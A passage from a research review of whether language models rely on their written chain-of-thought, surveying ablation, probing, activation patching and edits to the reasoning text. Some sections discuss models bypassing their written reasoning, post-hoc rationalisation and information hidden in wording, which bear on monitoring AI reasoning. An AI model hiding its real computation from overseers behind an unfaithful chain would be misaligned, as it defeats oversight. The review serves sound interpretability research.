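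I expect this to explain only part of the result, because Anthropic's ablation applied to every pass. That is more like removing the concept in all of Ouro's remaining loops, which did reduce accuracy. Rebuilding also gets harder as a solution goes on. The model needs one multiplication to recover 24, but to recover 15 without reading its working, it has to multiply and then subtract in a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues found that silent reasoning of this kind depends on the J-space.

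### Removing attention heads

Other researchers have removed attention heads instead of directions. Each layer has many heads, and they differ in which earlier positions they read and what they copy from them.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads. Some of these, which the paper calls receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences in a long chain of thought. To test how much the model needs the receiver heads, the team removed them and ran the model sixteen times on each of 32 competition maths problems that it solved only some of the time. As a control, they removed other heads from the same layers.

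The intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference. Removing 256 reduced accuracy to 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for controls, and removing 512, more than a quarter of the total, reduced it to 27.7% and 37.3% respectively. Most of the drop at 512 therefore came from losing so many heads of any kind, and removing receiver heads rather than controls lowered accuracy by about ten more percentage points.

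The model could lose a striking number of heads before its written reasoning suffered. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that its chains of thought, which sometimes exceed 10,000 tokens, give it many chances to correct errors. Writing out maths could give Sonnet 4.5 similar chances, although GSM8K solutions are far shorter. Bogdan and colleagues didn't test direct answers, so their experiment can't show whether writing made the model more robust.

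Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested both in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 32 simple word problems from the SVAMP dataset. To choose which heads to remove, they copied the output of individual heads from a run with written steps into a run where the model answered directly. They zeroed the heads that moved the direct run closest to the written one, about 12 per problem. They also gave the model the bare equation for each problem, such as "28 − 15 =". The table shows how many of the 32 problems the model got right.

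| | Written steps | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected heads removed | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Random heads removed | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Here the written steps offered no protection. Removing the selected heads reduced the score with written reasoning to zero, while direct answering kept some of its already low score. Even removing heads at random cut both scores by roughly half. Anthropic's maths comparison lacked this sort of control, and the result gives no sign that writing protects a model against damage in general. But a difference of one or two problems could be chance, and a model this small may have little in common with Claude.

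The comparison between selected and random heads is also imperfect because the selected heads were mostly in the middle layers, while the random ones could come from any layer. To address this problem, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses 1,000 random sets, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the set under test. Dura and colleagues also removed heads selected for their response to random noise. This left only 4 or 9 written solutions correct, depending on how they ranked the heads, so part of the effect may come from picking heads that are easy to disrupt.

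#### Why removing heads is different

A transformer can move information from one position to another only through its attention heads. When the model has written "24" and is about to subtract 9, a head has to bring the 24 to the current position. Anthropic's ablation removed directions from the residual stream but left every head in place, and it did not touch the early layers, where written tokens enter the network, so the model could still read its text, at least in part. Removing heads can prevent the model from reading its text and therefore from using the results it has written.

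Heads also keep the model from losing its place in a written solution. In one SVAMP problem, the model had to find how many 4-square-foot tiles would cover a 2-by-12-foot floor. The ablated model wrote that the area was 24, but then kept repeating the multiplication and never divided by 4. In another case, it confused the problem with the worked example in its prompt and started dividing planks among six friends. Direct answers went wrong in similar ways, such as repeating the example's answer, but they gave the model far fewer chances to lose its place.

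The receiver heads in *Thought Anchors* may matter for the same reason. They attend mostly to sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and attend little to the calculations. The method for finding them ignored pairs of sentences fewer than four apart, so it would tend to miss a head that retrieves a number from the previous line. Removing the receiver heads probably hurts the model's ability to follow its plan more than its ability to look up an intermediate result.

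Both studies show that a model needs working internal components to use what it has written. This would be true no matter how much of the computation the text carried, so neither study is good evidence against externalisation.

### When the intervention changes what the model does

Every ablation study assumes that the damaged model works roughly like the intact one, minus the missing part. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that a much smaller intervention can break this assumption. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a master's project at Brown University, they changed a digit in the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and showed that the change itself altered how much the model relied on the text.

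The task was to add two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. Kang and colleagues changed the number at the start of the second sum from 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641. It followed the altered number in only 21.1% of 256 problems. At first glance, the model seems mostly not to have used what it had written.

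But the model might have detected the inconsistency and used other information instead. To test this, the team recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 unaltered addition problems and imposed them on the altered problems. The model then followed the wrong number 73.3% of the time. When the team instead imposed patterns from altered runs, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. The model seems to read and use this number normally, but to read it much less when it looks wrong.

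When Kang and colleagues changed activations between layers 5 and 19 to swap in the altered number, the model's answer usually followed that number. When they made the swap in earlier or later layers, the model usually kept to the original answer. They suggest that the early layers check the text for errors, so a change made after this check goes undetected, while a very late change comes after the answer has been determined.

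The 73.3% warrants caution for two reasons. First, imposing an attention pattern is also an intervention, and it could force the model to depend on a number it would normally combine with other information. The paper acknowledges that interventions can create false positives by activating a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Second, in the paper's example, the correct 511 is still in the text just before the altered 611. A model that answers 541 may have read the correct number, and so may still have been using its written reasoning.

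The altered digit made GPT-OSS rely less on the text, so a simple edit would underestimate how much it normally relies on it. The J-space ablation could cause the opposite error. Removing a model's internal store could make it rely more on the text, so performance that survived the ablation would overestimate its normal reliance. A model that falls back on the text only when its internal copy is weak would score the same after ablation as one that had relied on the text all along.

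The method of ablation can also affect the result. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) compares three ways of switching off an internal broadcast in four models: setting it to zero, replacing it with an average, and replacing it with the broadcast from an unrelated case. The main finding held under all three methods, as the models became much worse at combining information and lost 205 to 293 correct answers out of 512. The apparent side effects depended on the method. On questions that the paper classes as local, the first two methods changed the score by at most 17 answers, but the third lowered it by up to 76. Gurnee and colleagues used only one ablation method for their fourteen tasks, so it is hard to know which of the smaller differences between those tasks would remain under another.

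A clear answer for one model may not apply to another. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines how Olmo-3, an open model, does long addition at successive stages of training. The role of the written steps differed between stages, and the paper concludes that accuracy alone does not show how strongly a model depends on them.

Sonnet 4.5's ability to do written maths after ablation therefore shows that text can carry a computation when the workspace is impaired, but not that it normally does so. Researchers could still help settle this by altering a written number in both an ablated and an intact model. They would need to impose normal attention patterns, as Kang and colleagues did, because the model's reaction to the altered number could otherwise hide the difference. They could also repeat the test at each of Anthropic's three ablation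 strengths to see whether the model follows the altered number more often as the damage increases.

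## Tracing intermediate results inside the model as it writes

Ablation shows what a damaged model can still do. To find where an intact model works out its results, researchers can look for where each result first appears in its activations. If the model works through its written steps, each result should appear at about the point where the model writes it. If the model already has the answer and the steps only present it, the answer should appear before the first step. In multi-step arithmetic and in counting, the answer depends mainly on what happens at the written steps. The evidence is weaker for questions a model can answer from memory, but it suggests the steps often make little difference.

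### Reading a value with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. To find out whether a model has worked out the value of B by a certain token and layer, researchers run the model on thousands of problems with different values of B. They save the activation vector h from that place each time and train the probe to predict B from h. Most studies use a linear probe, which gives every possible value v a score and picks the highest:

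score(v) = w(v) · h + b(v)

Training sets the weights w(v) and the constant b(v). If the probe then predicts B correctly on new problems, the activation contains B in a form that is easy to read. The J-lens needs no labelled examples of this kind. It showed Claude reaching 21, 42 and 49 in turn as it silently worked out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7.

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the value the probe reads. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count short records scattered through a long passage. A linear probe on the activations at each record explained 91% of the variance in the running count in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-E4B. But when the researchers shifted the activations at the last record along the probe's direction, they could not reliably raise or lower the model's answer. They tried this on only ten prompts per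 model, but the result shows why researchers follow probing with an intervention.

A linear probe can also compute a value that the model itself may not have computed. For example, if an activation holds 2 and 3 as quantities, the probe can get 5 from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. A low probe score doesn't prove that a value is absent, because the model may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

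### When the answer appears in multi-step arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes to find when models compute each value in a short set of equations. One problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model a fixed format for the solution. For this problem, the model copies both equations, writes B = 5, copies the first equation again, replaces B with 5 to get A = 1 + 5, and finally writes A = 6. Every value is a single digit. The five types of problem differed in the number of operations needed, the order of the equations, and whether the question included an unnecessary equation. The models solved nearly all the problems.

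The team trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so memorising sums would not have helped. They treated a value as present from the first position where a probe at any layer was right more than 90% of the time.

The hardest problems needed three operations, as in A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2. The table shows how well the best probe read each value in Qwen2.5-7B, with two values from easier problems for comparison.

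| Value | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in an easier problem that states B = 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| C in the three-step problem | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B in the three-step problem | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A, the answer to the three-step problem | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| C in a problem whose answer doesn't need C | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, so the final answer was barely readable before the model started writing. Probe accuracy for C, B and A then passed 90% in that order, each in the equation that states its value. The team repeated the test on the two-step problem with nine models of 3 to 34 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families. Before the chain of thought began, the best probe read the final answer correctly in only 18–26% of cases.

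The evidence is in the low scores that come before the perfect scores during the chain. The perfect scores are uninformative on their own, because a model about to write "6" must have something like 6 in its activations, and these models almost always wrote the right digit.

It is less clear whether the models had worked out the one-step values in advance. On the two-step problem, the best probe correctly identified B before the chain began in 50.5% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The models may have begun the sum while reading the question, or the probes themselves may have added the numbers.

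Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether these early traces affected what the model wrote. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with different answers and copied the activations for one equation, four layers at a time, from the first run into the second. They kept the written text in the second run fixed and checked whether the next value changed to match the first problem. Copying from the written steps could change the final answer, while copying from the question had little effect. Patching B = 2 + 3 in the question, where the probes had found a partial trace of 5, almost never changed the value that the model wrote for B, but patching the same equation where the model had copied it into its solution did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the models outside the Qwen family depended weakly on the question, so the early traces may have contributed a little there.

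The patches worked only in the same equation as the value the model was about to write, or in the last equation that stated something it needed. To write the 5 in A = 1 + 5, for example, the model used the earlier "B = 5" and did not add 2 and 3 from the question again. This matters for the ablation results because recalculating from the question was one way a damaged model could have recovered a missing value.

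The format of the solutions probably encouraged this behaviour. The model copied each equation into its solution just before solving it, so everything it needed was always a few tokens away. A solution to the pens problem in ordinary prose would give the model more reasons to look back at the question. The problems were also so short that some models might have been able to solve them in one pass. The results therefore show only what these models did when writing out their steps, which may not reflect what they could do without writing them.

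When Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong value, the probe had often read the correct one at an earlier step, which complicates the conclusion that the chain faithfully reflects the computation. In those cases, the activations had held correct information that the text left out. Kudo and colleagues could not explain these errors. Pan and colleagues cite this research as evidence that written reasoning is often an after-the-fact rationalisation, although Kudo and colleagues' published paper concludes the opposite for its own tasks.

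### One broad search or many narrow ones

The arithmetic in Shan and colleagues' counting task is easy, but a model has to find every record and count it only once. The passages had 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and contained up to 20 records, such as a city and its score. When models answered directly about the shortest passages, median accuracy across twelve comparisons fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Letting the models reason in writing first raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

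The team found that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B use attention differently when they answer directly than when they write a list first. A model that answers directly has to gather all the records at once. At the token just before the answer, the attention heads most involved in the search spread their attention over the equivalent of about 80% of the records. Writing a list splits the search into smaller steps, and certain heads attend mainly to the next record each time the model starts a new item.

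The narrow searches also make the running count easier to read from the model's activations. Using passages with ten records, the team tested whether a simple classifier could tell from Qwen's activations how many records the model had counted so far. The classifier was right 98% of the time at the items in the written list, but only 46% of the time at the records in the passage when Qwen answered directly.

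Several interventions showed that the model uses these activations. When Shan and colleagues removed the heads that look for the next record, the rate of failing to list the right next item rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 points when they removed random heads from the same layers.

They then tested where the final count comes from. They kept the finished list fixed and set the activations at the original records to zero. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. When they zeroed the activations at the written list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. Zeroing can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the missing information, but zeroing the activations at the original records did no harm. This is strong evidence that the models counted from the list they had written rather than the passage.

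To look for a count that the model keeps but doesn't write, the team used a list without numbers. They copied activations from one list item into the item before it, at a single middle layer. For example, when the model had just listed the third record, it received the activations from the fourth and then tended to skip ahead to the fifth. This happened in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma, compared with none in Qwen and two in Gemma when the team copied the item's own activations back into it. After skipping ahead, the model almost always continued from the new place without further copying.

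The written words did not change in this test, so what the model did next depended on more than the words. Shan and colleagues interpret the copied activations as containing an internal counter, but they acknowledge that the activations also contain the record's content. The model might have used that content to find whatever comes after the fourth record, without keeping a count. Either way, a reader could work out the model's position by counting the items in the list, so little of importance was hidden.

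Written counting has its own weakness, because one missed record makes the total wrong. If the model misses each record with probability γ, the chance of counting N records correctly is about

(1 − γ)^N

With a 2% chance of missing each record, the model would count 20 records correctly about 67% of the time. Longer passages make each search harder, and accuracy fell most when a long passage contained many records.

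The difference between the two kinds of search can come from the training text alone. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to count certain letters in scrambled Shakespeare. The one trained on examples that listed those letters before the total reached 95% accuracy and developed heads that look for the next letter. The one trained on examples with only the total stopped improving at 21% and developed heads that look at all of those letters together.

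### Routes that run beside the text

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of written reasoning, traced how Llama-2 7B worked through logic problems about invented creatures. One problem states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. The model can't answer from memory because the creatures don't exist. The team divided each written solution into ten subtasks, in which the model chose what to write next, copied a statement from the question or inferred a new one.

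At each subtask, several attention heads, all from about the middle of the network onwards, wrote the answer into the residual stream in parallel. Different heads took the answer from the worked examples in the prompt, the question, or the model's own written steps. How much the model used its own steps varied by subtask.

This is good evidence of parallel routes, but not that the model solves the whole problem without writing out the steps. The model has to take "Max is a lempus" from the question to copy it into its reasoning. When it later concludes that Max is bright, the word "bright" appears both in the question and in a statement it has copied, so two heads could find the word in different places without solving the problem in two ways.

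Other work suggests that models can carry out steps they don't write. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models wrote placeholders instead of their reasoning steps. The logit lens could still recover the missing steps from the deeper layers, though a reader could not have found them in the text.

#### Measuring how much an answer depends on the chain

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried to express a model's dependence on its reasoning as a single number, which they call CoT-mediated influence (CMI). They give the model a prompt that includes reasoning and record the log probability of a fixed answer. They then replace the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a prompt without reasoning, and measure how far the log probability falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of randomly chosen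 tokens outside the reasoning. If D is the fall from patching the reasoning, C is the fall from the control, and any rise counts as zero, then

CMI = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

If D is 3 and C is 1, the CMI is 0.5. A CMI of 1 means only the reasoning tokens mattered. The paper calls 1 − CMI the bypass score and interprets it as the degree to which the model produced the answer without using its reasoning.

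In a pilot test on the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, both question-answering items had a CMI of 0. Three arithmetic items scored 0, 0.08 and 0.125, and three logic items scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. The paper also reports nearly complete bypass on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where 17 of 20 scores were exactly 0 and the highest was below 0.01.

These results are much weaker evidence of bypass than they seem. The TruthfulQA prompts contained no reasoning, only the instruction to think step by step, so there was almost nothing for the answer to depend on. For StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the prompts contained facts and sub-questions from the dataset instead of the model's own reasoning.

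The formula can also give zero when the reasoning matters a great deal. If patching the reasoning and patching the control tokens each lower the log probability by 5, the CMI is zero, although the answer depends heavily on both. Because the control tokens can come from the question, a model that uses the question and the reasoning equally would appear to ignore its reasoning.

Averaging over layers lowers the scores further. The arithmetic item with an average of 0.08 reached the maximum of 1.0 in some groups of layers. This would be expected if the model uses the reasoning at a certain depth, since patching the reasoning tokens would have no effect after the information has moved elsewhere. The source of the replacement activations may also be a problem, because the paper describes copying them from the same token positions in the shorter prompt, and some of those positions may contain the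 answer itself.

The results on maths word problems are more useful, because those prompts contained worked reasoning. On 20 GSM8K problems, the CMI averaged about 0.37 and ranged from 0 to 0.87, with five scores of zero. The model was DialoGPT-large, a 2019 chatbot with about 800 million parameters, and the reasoning came from the dataset. The test measured how much supplied text affected the probability of a supplied answer, which may differ from how a capable model uses reasoning it has just produced.

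### Getting the right answer from a wrong chain

Activations at the written tokens can be useful even when the text is wrong. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them with written steps and 8.7% when it answered directly. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% with written steps and 19.8% directly.

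The team copied the activation at one written token and one layer into the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer, then let the model continue as usual. They repeated this for every token in the written solution at about half the layers. At least one copied activation led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. For Llama, this included all but six of the roughly 200 problems it had got wrong with written steps.

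These percentages overstate how reliably patching works, because they count a problem as solved if any one of its patches worked, and a 150-token solution gives roughly 2,500 patches in Llama. A typical patch succeeded between a fifth and a third of the time, depending on the layer. When the team replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still led to the right answer, so some patches probably worked just by disrupting the model's tendency to answer immediately.

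What Llama wrote after a patch suggests what the activations contained.

| Output after the patch | Patches that led to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| A full written solution | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right about as often as it was without any patch (8.7%). It succeeded mainly when the patch made it write out its reasoning again, despite the instruction not to. In most cases, then, the activation led the model to write a new solution, often better than the first, and did not itself contain a finished one.

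The tokens that worked best support this explanation. In both models, patches from the first quarter of the solution worked most often, although the model had done little of the calculation by then. In Llama, patches from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the numbers going into a calculation and 19.2% for the results. If the patches worked by supplying intermediate results, those from the results should have worked best. Later tokens did contain a little more of the answer. When the patched model wrote only an answer, it was right 15.3% of the time with a patch from the last quarter and 9.1% with one from the first.

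This qualifies the idea that "the computation is in the text" but doesn't refute it. The activation at a word such as "eats" can hold information about how to approach the problem that a reader can't get from the word, so a wrong chain doesn't show that the model lacked what it needed to solve the problem. But the model usually had to write its steps again to turn that information into an answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning can persist in a model's internal states when the text doesn't fully reflect it, but their results are equally consistent with a model that makes a mistake on its first attempt and succeeds on another.

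In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They took features from the model's activations on GSM8K prompts that contained three worked solutions and put them into runs on prompts with only the problem. This raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable benefit in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

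Randomly chosen features often helped the larger model more than the features that differed most between the prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features. But they read the activations in an early layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their experiment therefore shows that worked examples prepare a larger model differently for a problem, but it doesn't show whether the model later uses the steps it writes.

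### Which tasks depend on the written steps

The clearest evidence that models compute through the written steps comes from tasks in which each step needs the previous step's result and the model can't recall the answer. Kudo's equations and Shan's counting task both fit this description. In both, intervening at the written steps changed the answer, while intervening at the question or passage had little effect. However, both tasks are artificial, with solutions in a regular format, and the models were open-weight and much smaller than today's leading systems.

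A model is most likely to reach its answer without relying on its written reasoning when it can answer from memory or with a quick judgement. Kudo and colleagues discuss work by Kyle Cox, who could predict a model's final choice between two answers from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. This worked for tasks such as sports questions, but much less well for a logical deduction task. The effect of written reasoning on accuracy follows a similar pattern. According to Pan and colleagues, an analysis of 20 benchmarks found large gains mainly in maths and symbolic logic, and much smaller or negative effects elsewhere. If a model does equally well without the written steps, we have less reason to expect its answer to depend on them.

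Models seem to rely partly on their written steps when solving logic puzzles and maths word problems. Llama-2 used both the question and its written steps to solve puzzles about invented creatures, and CMI scores for word problems varied widely, though that measure is unreliable. A word problem often includes some steps that are easy to do without writing them down and some that are not. A model could therefore use some of its written results and ignore others in the same solution, and an average over the whole chain would not show this.

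Even in the clearest cases, patching the activations at a written token replaces all the information they hold, not only the printed digit. Patching can therefore show that the model used the position where it wrote "B = 5", but not that it used the 5 a reader sees. Testing whether it used the visible 5 requires changing the text itself.

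## Editing, shuffling and removing the written steps

If a model takes its intermediate results from the text, changing the text should change its answer. Researchers have tested this by cutting chains short, inserting errors, replacing steps with filler, rewording them and shuffling them. In some tests, the model continues writing after the change, which shows whether later steps depend on earlier ones. In others, it must answer immediately, which shows only how it gets an answer from the finished text. The results suggest models need written steps for problems they can't solve directly, but can often repair or replace any single step.

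### Cutting the chain short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced or adapted most of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models, so their numerical results are now mainly of historical interest.

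In the first test, early answering, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, having the full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model had little need for written steps on ARC, where it got 88% of the harder questions right without them, compared with 28% on AQuA. But a chain can influence answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain had more influence than on any task except AQuA, yet accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

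A model can use its written steps and still give the same answer when some of them are removed. Suppose an experimenter cuts the working of the pens problem (4 boxes of 6 pens, minus 9, shared among 3 classes) after "4 × 6 = 24", and the model still answers 5. It probably did the subtraction and division silently, so it didn't need those two steps written out. But it may have read 24 from the text, and it might also have read 15 if the text had included it.

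If removing text changes the answer, the text contributed something, but the size of the effect is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) examined models trained with rewards for changing their answers when an experimenter cut the chain. These models learned to put less useful information in the text, so they had to guess wherever the chain was cut. Under two such rewards, 27% and 30% of chains explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under the paper's proposed reward.

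### Inserting an error

In their second test, Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the chain to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. If the answer changes, the model probably used the altered sentence. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the sentence or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test, with AQuA and LogiQA again depending most on the text.

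*Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems* (Tan, 2023) includes a problem about a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single fruit. The model wrote 6 × 20 = 120, then 120 + 67 = 187. Tan changed the first line to "6 × 20 = 206", deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

- If the model writes 206 + 67 = 273 and answers 273, the altered value has carried through, and the model took it from the text.
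- If the model writes 120 + 67 = 187 without comment, it has silently corrected the value.
- If the model writes that 6 × 20 is actually 120 and then answers 187, it has corrected the value openly.

In the silent case, the model could have got 120 by multiplying again, since the altered line still contains "6 × 20", or by using activations from the equals sign. The pass at that position produced 120 in the original run, and changing the next token doesn't affect it, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Only the second route would mean that the model was relying on a result stored outside the readable text.

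Tan tried this on GPT-3.5 and two other commercial models of the time, using 27 problems that all three had solved with correct working. The models' answers followed the altered values to a fairly large extent, and more so when the model was more accurate overall.

Later reasoning models are much better at recovering from errors inserted into their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took problems that nine open-weight reasoning models could all solve, edited the models' chains at five points, and sampled eight continuations each time. After a wrong step or an invented fact, most models still reached the right answer in a majority of continuations on nearly every problem. Two 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% accuracy even when five wrong steps were interspersed with their own reasoning.

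Much of this recovery is visible in the text. Models normally expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences, and did so much more often just after an error. One wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and then went back to the problem statement. Under Lanham's test, these unchanged answers would count as a sign that the model had settled on its conclusion before reasoning. But a model has to read an error to reject it, so the test works less well on models that check their work. Using the test as a training target could also do harm. *CRoS* reports that models rewarded for following inserted errors explored less and corrected themselves less.

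Long chains also contain a lot of repetition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing or deleting one step rarely had a meaningful effect and attributed this to the model recovering the answer from the other steps. Testing whether a long chain matters therefore requires changing several steps at once.

### Replacing steps with filler

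Lanham and colleagues also ran Wei's test with dots on their eight tasks, using rows of dots up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on some.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a later version of the test, which replaces the chain with a single ellipsis and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This removes both the chain's content and the extra forward passes, so it shows whether the model needs its chain but not whether it needs the content or the passes.

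Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, kept the steps but hid their results. They asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, for example, "FDW" decodes to "CAT". GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% accuracy when it wrote one decoded letter per line.

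The team then told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In another version, they also told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. Both times, GPT-4 did about as badly as when it answered directly. The benefit therefore depended on having the letters in the text, since the format of the steps and the extra passes were not enough.

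However, GPT-4 seems to have combined the letters it wrote with what it already knew, and to have depended on the letters most when its knowledge was no help. When the answer was a common word and the shift was 13, it got 70 of 100 words right, but in 55 of those 70 cases at least one of the written letters was wrong. For example, it might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". It may also have partly memorised how to decode a shift of 13, which is common on the internet. When the shift was four and the answers were nonsense words, only one of its eight correct answers followed a faulty chain.

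Researchers have since trained models to compute over meaningless tokens, so both failures with filler tokens, in 2023 and 2024, reflect how the models in those tests behaved when prompted, not a limit of the transformer design.

### Paraphrasing

Rewording a chain tests whether a model has hidden information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the start of each chain without seeing the question, then let the original model finish it. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the meaning of the text mattered more than its exact wording.

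The result was different for later reasoning models. Of the seven changes that von Recum and colleagues tried, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it left the content correct. Reduced checking by the models is a likelier explanation than a hidden code in the original wording. The paraphrases had removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. They questioned themselves about half as often as usual, and most wrote shorter chains. A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore not enough to show that a model is hiding information.

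### How dependence changes with difficulty

Lanham and colleagues had already found signs that models depend more on written steps when a task is hard for them. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models of the same size also changed their answers more often on longer sums.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with two chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For each question a model had answered correctly in several steps, they changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operation. On the other two, they inserted a false claim, such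 as a confident statement that a wrong option was correct.

The researchers sorted the continuations into three groups, according to whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. The AI judge did not reliably distinguish ignoring the error from correcting it. Rewording its instructions changed the share of recovered answers that it classed as ignoring the error from 4% to 89%. It was much clearer whether the model had followed the error, and two human annotators agreed about this in all 500 cases they checked. The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

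| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BBH | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tasks they found harder. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where every subject had the same question format and types of error. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its normal accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its normal accuracy was 36%.

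The Gemma figure for BBH is probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. In a small random sample, annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% based on the automatic labels. The annotators' figures were lower for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

#### Difficulty or type of error

GSM8K was the easiest dataset for Gemma and also the only one with altered numbers, so Jia and Mu ran further tests to separate the two factors. False verbal claims on GSM8K misled Gemma only 6.5% of the time, so the type of error did not explain why it was rarely misled on that dataset. Altered numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic problems misled it 64.5% of the time. The size of the alteration hardly mattered; adding 1 to a number was as misleading as doubling it.

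In a statistical analysis of all 28,584 Gemma continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. But the type of error had a large effect in hard arithmetic, where verbal claims misled Gemma only 18.6% of the time. Altered numbers also had much less effect on two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions (18.9%) and counting objects (16.2%). An altered value seems most likely to affect the answer when the model needs it for a calculation it finds hard.

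Errors near the start of a chain did more damage than later ones. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through, partly because an early error had more steps left to affect.

#### Whether easy chains are decorative

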